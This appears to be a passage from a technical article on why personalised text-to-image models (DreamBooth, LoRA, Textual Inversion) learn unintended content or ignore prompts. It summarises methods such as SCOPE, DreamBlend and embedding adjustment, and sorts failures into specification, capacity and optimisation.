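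The deviation measures differences between the ten models, not between flowers, so it does not support the researchers' conclusion that a few classes suffer badly while most are unaffected. It does show that some training runs did much more harm than others, which is a reason to test each finished model.

DriftScope would be of limited help with the sofa because its DreamBooth tests used ordinary words without the trigger token. If [v] has stored the sofa while the word "sofa" still works normally, a search of this kind would miss it.

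### Finding the main concept in a LoRA

Qiu and colleagues use a method called SCOPE to look for the main thing a LoRA has learned. It is meant for sharing sites that need to know what an uploaded LoRA can generate when its description may be false. The site's moderator has the LoRA and its base model, but no trigger token, captions or training images.

SCOPE uses the fact that a LoRA responds more strongly to some inputs than to others. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, splits the correction $\Delta W = BA$ into input directions $v_j$ with strengths $\sigma_j$. For an input vector $z$, the size of the LoRA's response is

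$$\lVert \Delta W z \rVert_2^2 = \sum_j \sigma_j^2\,(v_j^{\top} z)^2$$

SCOPE first searches for prompts that line up with the two strongest directions in each layer it inspects, because such text changes the layer's output most. This step doesn't generate any images. SCOPE then generates images from a shortlist of prompts, with and without the LoRA, and selects a prompt whose LoRA images agree with those of the other candidates and differ from the base model's.

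On LoRAs of people and anime characters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the pictures found in this way had an average cosine distance of 0.114 from the target concept. PEZ, an older method that is given pictures of the target, reached 0.183. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the strongest directions with random ones, the distance rose to 0.334, so the directions carry information about the concept. In paired tests on two base models, training with a meaningless trigger, as the owner did, raised the average distance from 0.129 to 0.252.

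The method assumes that the intended concept leaves the strongest trace because all the training examples share it, while incidental content varies. This assumption is reasonable for a person photographed in 20 places. But in the owner's first set, the sofa appears as often as the dog and fills more of each picture. In the second set, the method would separate the dog from the four locations but not from its collar.

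In the layers SCOPE inspects, $z$ comes from the text, so if every photograph has the caption "a photo of [v] dog", the dog and the sofa are both attached to the same words, and no choice of input direction can separate them. A style LoRA trained only on foxes has the same problem if its captions never mention the fox.

The test could not have revealed this weakness, because the reference pictures for the target concept came from the LoRA itself, prompted with its real trigger. If a LoRA had learned a dog with a sofa, the references would show both, and a search that returned both would score well. SCOPE measures success by what the LoRA generates, which is what a moderator needs, rather than by what the person who trained it intended.

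SCOPE is more useful for checking a stranger's file than one's own, since the owner of a file already knows the trigger and can generate pictures with it. Qiu and colleagues tested it only on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and it looks for a single dominant concept. They warn that a failed search is not evidence that a file is harmless.

### When more training makes the prompt weaker

Varied photographs and careful captions do not prevent every fault. In *DreamBlend*, Ram, Neiman and colleagues tested a DreamBooth model at different steps of its training on a backpack. Their prompt was "a backpack on a cobblestone street", with the trigger token before "backpack". At step 5, the model drew a good street but the wrong backpack. At step 250, the backpack was right, but a bush in the scene had turned into tree bark from the training photographs. By step 1,000, the model was just reproducing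 those photographs.

The attention maps changed along with the pictures. At first, "cobble", "stone" and "street" had their largest weights on the street. By step 1,000, the weights for every word were mostly on the backpack. Ram and colleagues call this catastrophic attention collapse.

Their remedy combines two saved stages of the same training run. The early model draws a picture from the prompt, and the program records its attention maps $A_{\text{ref}}$. The later model then starts from the same noise. At each denoising step, the program adjusts the latent $z$ so that the later model's maps $A$ move closer to the recorded ones:

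$$z \leftarrow z - \alpha\,\nabla_z \lvert A_{\text{ref}} - A \rvert$$

The number $\alpha$ controls the size of the adjustment. The result keeps roughly the layout of the early picture but contains the right backpack.

| Base model | Method | DINO | CLIP-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DreamBooth | 0.659 | 0.296 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DreamBlend | 0.675 | 0.308 |
| SDXL | DreamBooth with LoRA | 0.669 | 0.312 |
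| SDXL | DreamBlend | 0.678 | 0.313 |

DreamBlend's gain on SDXL is very small. People preferred its pictures to DreamBooth's in 61 per cent of comparisons, a visible but modest improvement. The method also depends on picking suitable training stages. Guidance stops working once the later model maps all noise to the training photographs, and the later model may be unable to correct a subject that has the wrong shape in the early picture.

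### A token that drowns out the other words

*Mitigating Semantic Collapsing Problem in Generative Personalization with Test-Time Embedding Adjustment* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related fault in the text vectors. A user may ask for a particular man wearing glasses and writing in a red notebook and receive little more than a portrait of him. Bui, Vu and colleagues call this semantic collapse because the long prompt has collapsed into the meaning of its trigger token.

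To measure unintended learning, researchers trained models on 16 photographs of one actor and put the new token for him into 200 varied sentences. As training continued, the text encoder's vectors for these sentences became more alike and moved closer to the vectors for simple prompts such as "a portrait of" the actor. The generated pictures resembled him more and matched the rest of the prompt less.

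Bui and colleagues trace the fault to a missing constraint. In Textual Inversion, the loss doesn't limit the length or direction of the learned vector, which grew far longer than the vectors of ordinary words such as "man" and moved away from them in direction. In DreamBooth, the word's own vector may stay fixed, but retraining the text encoder shifts the vectors for the whole prompt in a similar way.

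Their correction needs no retraining. It scales the trigger's vector to a chosen multiple of the class noun's length and then rotates it part of the way towards the class noun:

$$\hat v = \frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\tilde v + \frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\tilde c$$

Here $\tilde v$ and $\tilde c$ are the rescaled vectors of the trigger and the class noun, and $\theta$ is the angle between them. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the trigger moves a fifth of the way towards the class noun. For DreamBooth, the program applies the same formula to every token of the encoded prompt.

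For DreamBooth models of pets and objects, the correction raised the score for following the full prompt by 1.87 points out of 100 and the score for likeness to the subject by 4.57. For faces, it raised the prompt score by 0.64 but lowered likeness by 2.37. The loss of likeness makes sense, since moving [v] towards "man" removes some of what distinguishes this man from others. The correction cannot remove a collar while keeping the white ear, because both are part of the same vector.

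A dominant token sometimes helps. Early in training, a prompt about a man with a notebook can produce an image mostly of the notebook, and a stronger token restores the man to the image.

### Changes to people and things outside the photographs

*Adaptive Subspace Projection for Generative Personalization*, a follow-up to this work, shows the token affecting other figures. After training on one man, a prompt for him shaking hands with "a man" often gave the second man the same features. This differs from the confusion between two personalised terriers because the second man is meant to be generic. Even "kid", a word not used in training, could produce a child with some of the man's adult features.

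The researchers compared the encoded prompts with and without the trigger. If $p$ is the rest of the prompt, the difference is

$$r_p = \tau(p, [v]) - \tau(p, \text{man})$$

These differences pointed in similar directions across prompts, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.6, and a few directions accounted for most of their variation. The vectors for prompts containing only "man" had also become less varied, which suggests that the representation of the ordinary word had drifted too.

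Their method therefore takes the vectors for the ordinary prompt from the original text encoder and adds only the part of $r_p$ that lies along the main directions, two for faces and five for objects. This improved agreement with the prompt in most of their tests. As with the rotation, anything that always accompanied the man in his photographs can lie along the same directions as his face, in which case the method would keep it.

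### Which failures need more information from the user

A specification failure occurs when the user's inputs fit both the result they wanted and the one they got. The green sofa is an example because the owner's brother wanted to keep it.

Other failures would disappoint both users. In a capacity failure, the request is clear but the model cannot draw it, or the text encoder cannot represent it. DreamBlend failed on a prompt for a teapot on top of pink fabric because the base model could not follow that prompt either. In an optimisation failure, the model could have done better with the same data, but training went on too long or changed the model more than it needed to. Attention collapse and semantic collapse are optimisation failures. So is giving a second man the trained man's face, since hardly anyone who trains a model on one man wants every man to look like him. A developer can correct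 such faults for all users without asking what each one wants.

| What the owner observes | Likely cause | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| The base model fails the same prompt | capacity | another base model |
| An earlier stage of training drew the right dog and followed the prompt | optimisation | stopping earlier or correcting the token |
| The fault disappears when she adds a counterexample image | specification | more photographs, better captions or questions |

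The causes can overlap. The tree bark in the backpack pictures came from the training photographs, but it replaced the bush only after 250 steps. A specification problem can also remain unsolved because the base model has limited capacity, as when it cannot draw an engraved tag.

In the invented counts, the base model drew a bare neck in 19 of 20 pictures, so a simple lack of capacity does not explain the red collar. Looking at an earlier stage of training may not identify the cause, because a model that has not yet learned the dog will not draw its collar either. The owner would have to photograph the dog without its collar and train again with the same settings. If the new model draws a bare neck on request, the lack of such a photograph was probably the cause.
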